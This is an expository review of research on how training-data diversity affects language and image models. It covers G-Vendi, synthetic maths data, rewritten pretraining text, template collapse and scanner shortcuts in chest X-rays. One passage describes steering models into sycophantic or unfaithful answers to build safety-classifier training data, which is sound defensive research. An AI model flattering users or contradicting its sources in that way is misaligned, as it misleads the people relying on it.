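Jung and colleagues tested G-Vendi on mathematics and on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate a pool of 1.5 million examples for each task. From the two pools, they selected 300 subsets of 10,000, 50,000 or, for mathematics only, 100,000 examples. They chose some subsets at random, made some more diverse by sampling evenly from clusters, and made others less diverse by starting with a few examples and adding similar ones. They also mixed these kinds of subsets to make more. They used gradients to select some subsets and embeddings to select others, so that both kinds of diversity would vary.

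The fine-tuned models were Llama-3.2-1B for mathematics and DeBERTa-v3-large for language inference. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance was measured on seven benchmarks per task that differed from the examples used to build the pool. Each model's OOD score is its accuracy on a benchmark divided by the accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool, averaged over the benchmarks. A gain of three percentage points therefore raises this score more on a hard benchmark than on an easy one.

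The table shows the Spearman correlations with performance:

| Measure | Mathematics, OOD | Language inference, OOD | Mathematics, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Skill set entropy | 0.812 | – | 0.695 |
| Embedding Vendi | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.614 |
| Mean pairwise distance of embeddings | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.574 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.736 | 0.664 | 0.548 |
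| Average perplexity | −0.631 | 0.597 | −0.341 |

*Skill set entropy* is the entropy of the mathematical skills that a language model lists as necessary for each problem. It came closest to G-Vendi in mathematics, which suggests that variety of method matters more there than variety of wording. Unlike G-Vendi, it needs a list of skills for each subject.

*Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Fine-tuning on sets with higher perplexity produced models that were worse at mathematics but better at language inference, so perplexity isn't a general measure of useful diversity.

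In mathematics, G-Vendi had a clearly stronger correlation with performance than embedding Vendi did, and it explained more of the variation in performance (an R² of 0.82 compared with 0.66). In language inference, its correlation was only 0.05 higher. If the 300 subsets were spread evenly over the five combinations of task and size, each correlation would come from about 60 subsets, so a difference of 0.05 could be due to chance.

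The experiments also compare the effect of diversity with that of the number of distinct examples. On out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks, models trained on 10,000 diverse examples often did better than models trained on 100,000 less diverse ones from the same pool. This happened less often on in-distribution tests, where dataset size mattered more. Among sets of 100,000 examples, a G-Vendi score below about 40 was associated with worse in-distribution results, but increases above that level did not reliably help. The difference between OOD and in-distribution results makes sense if diversity mainly helps with unfamiliar problems, while additional similar examples give a model more practice at familiar ones.

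### Varied reasoning or varied topics

Jung and colleagues also created two datasets to find out what G-Vendi measures that embeddings miss. A language model wrote 100,000 maths problems for each dataset, based on existing problems and personas (descriptions of imaginary people). *DiverseReason* used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, while *DiversePersona* used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. DiverseReason therefore has more kinds of problem but fewer kinds of people, whereas DiversePersona might contain problems about a nurse, a farmer and a pilot that all require dividing a total by a rate.

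They then drew subsets from both datasets and trained models on them. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Dataset | Size | OOD performance | G-Vendi | Embedding Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 10,000 | 54.8 (3.5) | 63.2 (1.1) | 22.0 (0.9) |
| DiversePersona | 10,000 | 38.2 (8.0) | 51.9 (1.2) | 24.5 (0.5) |
| DiverseReason | 50,000 | 63.5 (2.6) | 103.6 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.5) |
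| DiversePersona | 50,000 | 42.1 (6.9) | 87.9 (1.2) | 31.2 (0.6) |

DiverseReason produced much better models with both 10,000 and 50,000 examples, and its G-Vendi score was higher at both sizes. Embedding Vendi gave it a lower score, which was clearly the wrong ranking at 10,000 examples, but at 50,000 the embedding scores were almost equal.

Selecting data by embedding Vendi would therefore have led to the worse dataset. But this is a single pair of datasets, which Jung and colleagues designed to separate topic from reasoning, so it shows that embedding Vendi can fail but not how often. They also used a general-purpose embedding model, and a different embedding can change a ranking, as Su and colleagues found with Wikipedia topics.

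### Does the proxy model matter?

G-Vendi would be less useful if it worked only with one particular proxy. Jung and colleagues tried two alternatives on maths subsets of 10,000 examples:

| Proxy | Correlation with the original G-Vendi | Correlation with OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (original) | 1 | 0.898 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.899 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.811 | 0.772 |

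The Llama proxy did slightly better than the original, possibly because the fine-tuned model was also Llama-3.2-1B. The proxy in the last row differs from the original only in having had no training in following instructions, which lowered the correlation by 0.13, almost as much as the gap between G-Vendi and embedding Vendi on the larger maths sets. The choice of proxy thus matters for G-Vendi much as the choice of embedding does for other measures.

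Jung's group also trained three models on the same five subsets. Subsets with higher G-Vendi scores again led to better out-of-distribution results, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B varied by up to 25.4% depending on the subset. Five subsets are too few for a reliable correlation, but the result suggests that the link between G-Vendi and performance is not limited to very small models. None of the models that Yang's and Jung's groups fine-tuned has more than 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether either measure predicts the performance of much larger models.

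### Generating data where gradients are sparse

*Prismatic Synthesis* is a method for creating more diverse data. It repeats three steps:

1. Group the gradients of the existing examples into clusters.
2. Have a language model write new examples, using some of the existing ones as a guide.
3. Keep only the new examples that belong to the smaller clusters.

Jung and colleagues used it to generate about a million maths problems with solutions. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote three solutions to each problem, and they kept the problem if at least two of the solutions gave the same answer. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on this data. The resulting model, PrismMath-7B, averaged 75.3% on seven maths benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on solutions from a 671-billion-parameter model, averaged 72.8% and did worse than PrismMath-7B on six of the seven.

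A model trained on 515,000 generated examples of language inference averaged 74.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for a model trained on the best mixture of existing datasets, which had 943,000 examples.

These results show that the method works well in practice, but not how much of the gain comes from diversity, because the datasets in each comparison also differ in who or what wrote them and how their creators filtered them. Jung and colleagues' comparison of Prismatic Synthesis with two simpler ways of generating maths data is a better test. One gave the language model examples only, and the other added personas. With both, performance stopped improving at around 50,000 to 100,000 problems, while with Prismatic Synthesis it continued to improve beyond 100,000. Personas helped most when there were fewer than 5,000 problems, so variety of topic does seem useful in small datasets.

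### When quality varies too

Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi's strong correlations appeared only because they controlled quality carefully, and that G-Vendi can't by itself show which of two datasets from different sources is better.

Developers train safety classifiers to detect toxic, false or otherwise harmful answers from language models. This requires examples of such answers, which well-trained models rarely give. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, produced them by adding a vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour such as flattering the user. They generated a dataset for each combination of four kinds of bad answer, four ways of finding the vector and seven vector strengths, then trained a classifier on each of the 112 datasets.

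A stronger push produced more of the intended behaviour, but it also made the answers less coherent and usually more alike. Only 29 of the 112 classifiers did better than one trained on answers obtained by simply prompting the model for bad behaviour.

Deshpande and colleagues then looked for a score that would predict the quality of a classifier before training. They started with the harmonic mean of two scores, one for how strongly the answers show the intended behaviour and one for their coherence. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low. They then added a measure of diversity as a third part. Across the 28 datasets for each kind of bad answer, the Pearson correlations with classifier performance included the following:

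| Score | Sycophancy (flattering the user) | Unfaithfulness (contradicting a given text) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and coherence | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| With lexical diversity within answers | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| With compressibility of the whole set | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| With share of unique four-word sequences | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Adding diversity made the correlation positive for all four kinds of bad answer, but it never exceeded 0.49. For sycophancy, two of the three diversity measures did not improve the prediction. In a further experiment with 24 datasets, the researchers added the vector at only one layer of the network and found correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. These correlations are for the combined score, so they don't show how much diversity contributed.

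Diversity predicts less here than in Jung and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the datasets differed greatly in quality, the diversity measures reflected only wording, and varying the strength of the push changed everything at once. The study is therefore a realistic test of whether diversity is useful as a practical guide, but it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity well.

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) found a much higher correlation, 0.973, between its own diversity score and the accuracy of models fine-tuned on synthetic school maths problems. But it compared only seven datasets, which differed mainly in how varied their problem structures were. A score for how closely the data resembled the original problems had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy (−0.67, p = 0.099). With so few datasets, even a fairly large correlation may not be significant,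 so this does not show that resemblance is unimportant.

### Pushing the Vendi score to its maximum

As of late 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated either the NovelSum or the G-Vendi result for language models. Other researchers have started to use the measures, but using them doesn't test whether they predict performance better than other measures do. *Spokes* (2026) uses G-Vendi to choose pretraining data, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) includes NovelSum among seven diversity scores.

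The study closest to a replication of Jung and colleagues' work uses images, and it contradicts their results. In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) selected equal-sized subsets of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and trained the same small image classifier on each. They calculated Vendi scores from loss gradients, but only for a network's last layer.

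Jung and colleagues had chosen not to search for the most or least diverse subsets. Bilmes and colleagues developed a faster way to update the eigenvalues when one example joins a set. This sped up the search about 35,000-fold and let them maximize the Vendi score directly. Over a moderate range, subsets with higher scores produced better classifiers, as in the earlier study. Beyond that range, accuracy fell as the score rose. The same pattern appeared when every subset had equal numbers of photographs from each class.

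A possible explanation is that a set with the maximum score contains too many unusual photographs. A dog behind a fence at night adds a new direction to the gradients, but a classifier also needs ordinary pictures of dogs. The result suggests that G-Vendi may be useful for comparing sets chosen without it, but harmful to maximize without limit. Prismatic Synthesis may avoid this problem because a language model first has to generate the examples, and the method then keeps those from a large share of the clusters instead of only the most extreme ones.

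Bilmes and colleagues found that facility location predicted accuracy best, although they calculated it from the same gradients. In Yang and colleagues' Qwen experiment, facility location had a correlation of only 0.08. The different tests may explain part of the contradiction. The ImageNet test photographs come from the same distribution as the pool, so a good subset should represent the pool. For OOD tests, rare examples that hardly affect facility location may be more valuable. But the studies also differ in data, models and embeddings, so checking this explanation would require comparing in-distribution and OOD tests on the same subsets.

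The ImageNet experiments are further evidence against the distinct count. With the same total amount of training, some subsets with 5% of the photographs produced better classifiers than others with 20%. Random subsets of the same size had almost identical scores and accuracy, so comparing only random subsets would wrongly suggest that the choice of examples hardly matters.

### Alternatives to gradient directions

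Computing gradients for large pools takes a lot of computation, and methods that need less may work as well or better. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) selects worked solutions that take different routes to the answer, fine-tunes models on them, and then trains the models further with reinforcement learning. In three public collections, the final models did better than those fine-tuned on examples chosen at random or chosen to be far apart in gradients, embeddings or wording, with relative gains of 1.2% to 10.8%. For a pool of about 2.1 million solutions, the method took about three hours on ordinary processors, while the gradient and embedding methods needed 64 to 232 hours of GPU time.

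This result fits the comparison of DiverseReason with DiversePersona, where variety of reasoning also helped. It suggests that gradients measure that variety only indirectly. However, the study compared ways of selecting data, and choosing examples with distant gradients is not the same as maximizing G-Vendi.

Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, tested the influence argument more directly. An example's influence is how training on it changes the loss on a set of reference texts. They built equal-sized groups of synthetic examples with nearly the same average individual influence. The groups' measured effects varied much more than they would have if individual influences simply added up, because examples can reinforce or cancel each other.

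Adding up the influence of a group's members predicted the group's effect less accurately when their gradients were more varied. The prediction error had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 to 0.63 with the average squared distance of the gradients from their mean, compared with at most 0.48 with the Vendi score and 0.57 with a measure of compressibility. These correlations don't show that groups with varied gradients were better for training. The approximation that motivates G-Vendi is probably least reliable for the sets with the highest scores, which may be another reason to check performance when maximizing the score.

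## Pretraining experiments that change the variety of the data

A fine-tuned model learned most of what it knows during *pretraining*, the first stage of training on a large collection of general data, and that knowledge may make up for gaps in the fine-tuning set. In pretraining experiments, the model starts with random parameters, so everything it can do comes from the data under test. These experiments take much more compute than fine-tuning, so researchers usually run them on small models.

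Pretraining data can be made more varied without training for longer, either by using more distinct examples or by choosing examples that differ more from each other. Suppose a model would train on one million photographs, a hundred times each, from an archive covering one country. With the same compute, it could train on ten million photographs from that archive ten times each, which raises the number of distinct photographs tenfold. It could instead train on one million photographs from fifty countries, a hundred times each. The number of distinct photographs would stay the same, but a similarity-based measure such as the Vendi score would probably rise.

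### More unique images for the same compute

*On Pretraining Data Diversity for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) varies the number of unique images. In *self-supervised learning*, a model learns from images without labels, for example by recognizing that two crops come from the same photograph. The study keeps the total amount of training fixed, so images in a smaller set are repeated more often. It covers seven self-supervised methods and uses large photo collections such as ImageNet and YFCC100M.

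Pretraining on more unique images led to features that worked better on later tasks, but only when the pretraining images were similar to those of the later task. Even very large numbers of images from the web or from an image generator did not make up for a mismatch. The number of unique images is therefore a reasonable guide to representation quality for comparing sets from one suitable source, where each new photograph is likely to add something relevant, but a poor guide for choosing between sources.

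### Rewriting web pages

Language-model developers increasingly use another model to rewrite web pages before training on them. This makes it possible to change the form of the data while the subject matter stays roughly the same. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, ran a large set of such experiments. A typical run has four steps:

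1. Take pages from the most educational part of FineWeb, a large collection of web text.
2. Have a small language model, the generator, rewrite every page according to one prompt, such as "turn this document into a maths word problem with a solution".
3. Mix about 10.5 billion tokens of rewritten text with the same amount of original text.
4. Train a new model with 1.2 billion parameters, the student, on these 21 billion tokens, and average its results on 12 benchmarks in six categories.

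With the same generator, Gemma 3 1B, the average score depended heavily on the prompt:

| Training data | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions (FAQ) | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM, the best plain web collection tested | 13.77 |
| Paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
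| Summaries | 13.01 |
| The FineWeb pages without rewriting | 11.82 |

Students also learned more from a mixture of original and rewritten text than from either alone:

| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Tutorials alone scored 12.32 and the original pages alone 11.82, so the mixture should score about 12.1 if the two had no effect on each other. It scored 14.30. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to benchmarks of everyday language and common sense, and argue that rewritten text lacks the linguistic variety of the web. Repetition may explain part of the gain, since a model trained only on rewritten text needs twice as much of it and may see more of it twice. Maths problems hardly benefited from mixing.

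This result favours variety, but entropy would not have predicted how much of each kind of text to use, because the content of the data mattered more than the balance between the types. A further experiment varied the share of rewritten text from 10% to 90%, with SmolLM2 as the generator. If we count original and rewritten text as two types, the mixtures with 10% and 90% rewritten text both have an effective number of 1.38, but the students scored 15.1 with the first and 16.7 with the second. An even split has the highest possible effective number, 2, but the students scored 16.4 with it, below the 16.8 they reached with 60% or 80% rewritten text.

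The number of unique samples did not determine how the formats ranked either. When a prompt produced too little text, the team repeated some of it to reach the same total. Tables and maths problems tend to be short, so the students trained on them probably saw more repeats than the others, yet they scored best.

### Template collapse

Niklaus and colleagues also compared generators from six model families. The best student models were trained on the output of SmolLM2, although SmolLM2 followed instructions badly. Of the 1,000 SmolLM2 maths outputs the researchers examined, only 68% had complete solutions, and some were fragments of a few words. Every output from Qwen 3, a model of the same size, had a separate problem and solution.

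Their explanation is *template collapse*, in which a generator that follows instructions very consistently writes nearly every text to the same pattern, leaving the student less to learn from each additional one. Of the 1,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 115 began with identical text, while the most common beginning among SmolLM2's outputs occurred three times.

A larger audit covered 10,000 maths outputs from each family and compared their first ten characters. The table adds each family's average student score over the four best prompts (maths, tables, FAQ and tutorials), calculated from the published benchmark results:

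| Generator | Distinct openings | Share with the most common opening | Outputs without any digit | Correct equations | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 32% | 23.0% | 57.3% | 16.55 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 37% | 2.1% | 71.1% | 15.54 |
| Granite 3 | 1,627 | 12% | 1.9% | 61.8% | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 25% | 0.7% | 71.6% | 14.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 36% | 7.7% | 68.1% | 14.72 |
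| Qwen 3 | 40 | 76% | 0.1% | 78.9% | 14.49 |

The families at the top and bottom fit the explanation, but those in between do not. Gemma 3 had almost as many openings as SmolLM2 but its students were the second worst, while Falcon 3 had about a quarter as many as Gemma 3, yet its students were the second best.

The Spearman correlation between distinct openings and student scores is 0.49. With only six families, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Without SmolLM2, the correlation falls to 0.10. Three of the families have scores within 0.15 points of each other, and changing only the random seeds made scores vary by about 0.2 points in the researchers' tests, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance.

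Other columns of the table predict the scores better than distinct openings do. The correlation is 0.66 for the share of maths problems with no digits and −0.71 for the share of correct equations. The correlation for distinct openings is weak evidence that they improve the scores, because the same reasoning would give even stronger support to the conclusion that incorrect equations help students. More likely, all three columns partly reflect something else about the generators.

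The count of openings is also a weak measure of variety, because it counts only distinct sets of first ten characters and ignores how often each occurs and what follows. Qwen 3's most common opening is the heading "Problem:", which can precede thousands of different problems. The effective number of openings at infinite order, which reflects only the most common opening, is 8.7 for Granite 3, 3.1 for SmolLM2 and 1.3 for Qwen 3, so Granite 3 is by far the most varied by this measure. The comparison also depends on the length of the opening. In the sample of 1,000, the most common beginning was 38 times as frequent for Qwen 3 as for SmolLM2. With ten characters, it was only 2.4 times as frequent.

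Finally, the audit covered one prompt, while the scores average four. SmolLM2's students also led with all eight prompts in a longer account of the project published by Hugging Face, the AI company where most of the researchers work. Template collapse could explain that lead only if it affected the other families with all these prompts, and the audit shows it only for maths.

### Other reasons why SmolLM2 might do well

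SmolLM2's training included practice in rewriting text, so it may simply be better at rewriting than models of similar size. Its advantage is also concentrated in SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about a passage. SmolLM2's students scored about ten points higher on SQuAD than the average of the other families, and this benchmark alone accounts for more than half of the gap between SmolLM2 and Qwen 3 in the overall score. On several other benchmarks, including the maths benchmark GSM8K, the families differ by only one or two points.

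One published sample suggests why. Given a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams and told to write a maths problem, SmolLM2 instead asked who Williams was and gave a short answer from the page. This is almost ideal practice for SQuAD, though it isn't a maths problem. If SmolLM2 often makes this mistake, models trained on its output may do well mainly because their data resemble the test, rather than because the data are varied.

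Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation. The researchers searched the rewritten data for ten-word sequences that also occur in the benchmarks. The data from Falcon 3 and SmolLM2, whose students did best, had the fewest matches.

Hugging Face's speed measurements indirectly measure another kind of variety, how freely a generator rewords the page. To save time, the team used a method that guesses the next few words by copying phrases from the prompt, and recorded how often the guesses matched the generator's own choices. A high match rate means the output stays close to the page's wording. For tutorials, the rate was 64–68% for SmolLM2 and 20–24% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 12B therefore changed the wording much more, but its students scored 14.23, compared with 15.88 for SmolLM2's. The match rate doesn't show how much the outputs differ from one another, and outputs that differ a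 lot from their sources could still all sound alike.

A cleaner test of template collapse would use only one generator. For example, one could have Qwen 3 write the same problems with one template and with a hundred, then train a student on each set. The format would then vary while correctness and subject matter stayed nearly constant.

### Mixing prompts and generators

The project's closest experiment to this mixed outputs from several prompts, several model families, or both. Such a mixture should contain more kinds of opening, layout and phrasing than the output of one model with one prompt. No mixture was significantly better than the best single combination of prompt and model. Hugging Face describes the performance as averaging, meaning that a mixture of a strong and a weak dataset did about as well as one would expect from its parts.

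This is more direct evidence against template collapse than the comparison of families is for it. If uniform templates were holding students back, a mixture of several templates should do better than the average of its parts, as the mixture of tutorials and original pages did. However, original web pages add styles and everyday situations that are missing from all the rewritten formats, whereas a table and an FAQ made from the same pages may add little to each other.

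The same reasoning applies to FinePhrase, the project's public dataset. It contains 1.35 billion samples, but they come from only 339 million web pages, each rewritten by SmolLM2 as a maths problem, a table, an FAQ and a tutorial. The count of distinct samples is therefore about four times the number of pages. The highest published score for FinePhrase, 17.18, comes from a student model trained on the tables mixed with original text, without the other three formats. The experiments give no reason to expect that adding those formats would raise the score in a run of the same length.

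Varied formats might help in a longer run. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, reports that varied ways of generating text are critical for continued gains when training reaches trillions of tokens. Niklaus and colleagues trained on 21 billion, about a hundredth as much or less, so their model may not have had time to learn everything one format can teach. This would be similar to the result for small transformers trained on Markov chains, where a number of tasks that was sufficient in a short run was too small in a long one. But DatologyAI sells data curation, and it also used different prompts and data, so the length of training is only one possible explanation for the disagreement.

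*BeyondWeb* also tested adding conversational text, which makes up only 2.7% of web text although people often use language models for conversation. The addition improved performance on downstream tasks, but the benefit levelled off quickly as the share of conversational text grew. A rare style may need to be present but not common, which would favour measures that give weight to rare types, such as low-order diversity.

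Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared web text, rewritten text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these in more than 1,000 training runs. According to Hugging Face's summary, models trained on data with about 30% rewritten text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than with web text alone, while purely synthetic data was never better than web text. Niklaus and colleagues also found that mixing helps, but their best proportion was 60–80%, and their maths problems beat every plain web collection even without mixing. The choice of prompt could explain both differences, since averaging over many kinds of rewriting would hide one unusually good format.

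### Can a score replace the training run?

Rewriting the text for one of Hugging Face's experiments could take thousands of hours of computing time, so a score that predicted the result in advance would be valuable. The team tried two classifiers that developers use to filter web text, one that rates how educational a text is and one from the DCLM project. For the DCLM classifier, the increase in score from the original to the rewritten text had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with student performance. For the educational classifier, the score of the rewritten text had a correlation of −0.08. That classifier gives low ratings to tables, FAQs and mathematical notation, which were among the most useful formats.

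Both classifiers measure quality, but a diversity measure called G-Vendi did better, according to a one-sentence summary in backlist's *Synthetic Data Playbook*. The summary reports that G-Vendi predicted quality across 83 pretraining experiments on synthetic data, where most other diversity measures failed. This would be important because Jung and colleagues tested G-Vendi only in fine-tuning and warned that it can't rank datasets that differ in quality. The figure of 83 is consistent with Hugging Face's project, which had 90 experiments and excluded seven from its analysis of quality scores because of a software error.

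However, Hugging Face's page had no results for G-Vendi in March 2026. Hugging Face concluded there that no measure that takes little compute can replace training and testing a model. The company may have added an analysis since then, but the summary gives no correlations and does not name the measures that failed or explain how "quality" was judged. Until those details are available, the claim should carry little weight.

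An earlier paper, *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (2024), modifies *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the number of training tokens. It replaces the number of tokens with a number of *effective* tokens, which depends on how diverse the text is and how synthetic it appears to another model. The researchers estimated the formula's constants from more than 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Using effective tokens is a sensible alternative to counting all tokens equally, but because the formula combines diversity with syntheticity, a good fit would not by itself show that diversity is responsible.

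### Effects that appear after fine-tuning

A diversity score from 2024 is calculated from clusters made by a language model. The model reads random samples from a collection, lists the characteristics that best describe how they differ, sorts the samples by those characteristics, and checks its own sorting. Unlike partition entropy, the score needs no embedding, and the reasons for each grouping are written out. The score still depends on which model sorts the samples and which differences it selects as important.

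"On the Diversity of Synthetic Data and Its Impact on Training Large Language Models" used 620,000 topics from Wikipedia to generate synthetic texts of varying diversity, then pretrained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on them. Collections that scored higher on the paper's diversity measure, LLM Cluster-agent, generally produced better models, both directly after pretraining and after fine-tuning. The diversity of the pretraining data affected performance more after fine-tuning than before it, even for the smaller model.

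This affects how we should interpret the rewriting experiments, which tested students directly after pretraining. Varied data may give a model features that barely affect its benchmark results at that stage but that later training can use. If so, the mixtures of prompts and generators that scored no better than their best component might still have produced better models for fine-tuning. Testing this would take little compute, because Hugging Face's existing students could be fine-tuned on one common dataset.

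## Studies of medical images and web text as collected

Most datasets come from hospitals, websites and archives that collected the data for other purposes. If one of these datasets is more varied than another, it usually also differs in size, quality, source and label frequencies. If it produces a better model, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Digits and chest X-rays

In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues tested diversity scores on one artificial and one real image collection. *MorphoMNIST* consists of handwritten digits that a program has altered by thinning or thickening the strokes, breaking them (fracture) or adding a bulge (swelling). They made nine training sets: one of plain digits, one for each alteration, and four that combined plain digits with one kind of altered digit. *PadChest* contains chest X-rays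 from a Spanish hospital, with radiologists' reports and patient details. From these they made five training sets: all the images, only those of women, only those of men, only those from a Philips scanner, and only those from an ImagingDynamics scanner.

They trained the same kind of network on each set, to recognize either the digit or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They measured performance by AUC, which for pneumothorax is the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

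The table shows Spearman correlations between each score and AUC. The paper reports three of them, and the rest are calculated from its rounded scores and AUCs. A dash means that the rounding is too coarse to determine the correlation.

| Measure | Digits | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning between texts (lower is more diverse) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fréchet inception distance to the test images (lower is better) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
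| Word overlap between texts (lower is more diverse) | 0.5 | – |
| Inception Score (how confidently and evenly a classifier sorts the images) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Similarity of metadata such as age, sex and scanner (lower is more diverse) | – | 0.4 |
| Vendi score, classifier features | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Vendi score, pixels | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Vendi score, edge directions | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The digit results don't help much in choosing a score, because all nine AUCs lay between 0.989 and 0.994. The mixed sets also had twice as many images as the others. The task was easy for the text scores because the captions were generated and named the alteration, as in "Image of a handwritten thin nine".

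For the X-rays, Sourget and colleagues conclude that image and metadata scores computed without a reference set may not be suitable for choosing training data. The evidence is weak, because with only five training sets even a correlation of 0.9 with AUC would not be statistically significant. The highest correlation, 0.8, comes from tiny differences in the average similarity of the reports, which was 0.52 to two decimal places in all five sets. The number of images has a correlation of 0.5 with AUC, higher than that of any reference-free image or metadata score, although four of the sets are almost the same size.

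| Training set | Images | With pneumothorax | Distance to test images | Vendi score (classifier features) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 0.57 | 5.24 | 0.796 |
| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 2.81 | 5.19 | 0.762 |
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 2.86 | 5.07 | 0.813 |
| Philips | 43,047 | 270 | 9.82 | 6.07 | 0.652 |
| ImagingDynamics | 43,413 | 36 | 13.17 | 3.96 | 0.546 |

The Philips images have a higher Vendi score than the full collection. The ImagingDynamics images are much more similar to each other, so adding them lowers the score.

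### What a reference set changes

The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) compares two sets of images by passing both through the same image classifier and measuring how much the resulting features differ in their averages and in how they vary:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the mean of a set's features, Σ is their covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0.

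The Vendi score measures how varied a set of images is, while FID measures how closely the set resembles a reference set. Sourget and colleagues used the test images as the reference, and variety improved the digit sets' FID because the test images included every alteration. If the test set had contained only plain digits, the plain training set would have been closest to it, and adding fractured digits would have made its FID worse. The full PadChest set has a very low FID because the test images are a randomly chosen fifth of the same collection.

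FID therefore had information about the test that the reference-free scores lacked. A hospital that knows which images its model will process can use FID this way, but someone preparing a model for unknown hospitals has no reference set. FID also relies on a classifier trained on everyday photographs. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) replaces that classifier's features with ones designed for medical images, and tests whether the distance predicts which of two unfamiliar datasets will reduce a model's performance more.

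### How a second scanner becomes a shortcut

Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident what makes a collection of chest X-rays diverse. The resident named the scanner first, because manufacturers process images differently, which gives them different textures. The resident considered patients' sex less important, since it affects how common a disease is more than how it looks. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the FID results, which place the single-scanner sets much farther from the test images than the single-sex sets.

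Adding a second scanner can lead the model to rely on the scanner when predicting disease, even though we might expect it to make the model more robust. In the training data, 0.63% of the Philips images show a pneumothorax, compared with 0.08% of the ImagingDynamics images. A network that recognizes the scanner can therefore lower its training loss by rating every Philips image as more likely to show the disease. This *shortcut* works only as long as the scanner and the disease are correlated. A network trained on images from one scanner can't learn it, because every image has the same cue.

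The AUCs for each scanner's test images suggest that the network did learn this shortcut:

| Training set | All test images | Philips test images | ImagingDynamics test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scanners | 0.796 | 0.636 | 0.525 |
| Both scanners, men only | 0.813 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| Philips only | 0.652 | 0.607 | 0.666 |

The network trained on the full collection has an AUC of 0.796 overall, but its AUC is much lower on images from either scanner alone. This is possible because 74 of the 77 positive test images come from the Philips scanner. A classifier that ignored the lungs and ranked every Philips image above every ImagingDynamics image would have an AUC of about 0.73.

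The harm to ImagingDynamics patients is less certain. The fall from 0.666 to 0.525 depends on three positive images, and the network trained on men from both scanners did better on the same three. The probabilities that the networks assigned to the correct answer during training are stronger evidence. When the training data included both scanners, these probabilities were clearly lower for the three positive ImagingDynamics images than for the other positive images. The three no longer stood out when the network was trained on Philips images alone. The researchers also found a clear separation between the scanners among healthy patients, who were far more numerous.

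The shortcut also complicates the correlations between diversity and performance, because recognizing the scanner raises a network's overall AUC, and networks trained on one scanner could not learn to do this. Part of FID's correlation of 0.7 may therefore come from its low diversity ratings for the single-scanner training sets. None of the image scores uses the labels, so none would change if the disease were equally common on both scanners.

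It is still unclear what the network recognizes. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, point out that the ImagingDynamics images have a letter "R" in the corner, so the cue could be the letter or the texture. They trained simple classifiers on features from 17 points in an existing medical network, but could not tell which of the two was the cue. They also found duplicate images in PadChest, and a skull X-ray with lung-disease labels.

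### Adding a hospital

A larger experiment found the same problem when data came from different hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used four public chest X-ray datasets, including PadChest, and nine labels. They trained networks on one dataset, then on that dataset plus a second, and tested them on both. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients from each hospital and reported the lowest of the four values.

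Adding images from the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons. The test included that hospital, so the added images made the training data more similar to the test data. FID would therefore probably have improved in many of the cases where the worst-off patients got less accurate diagnoses.

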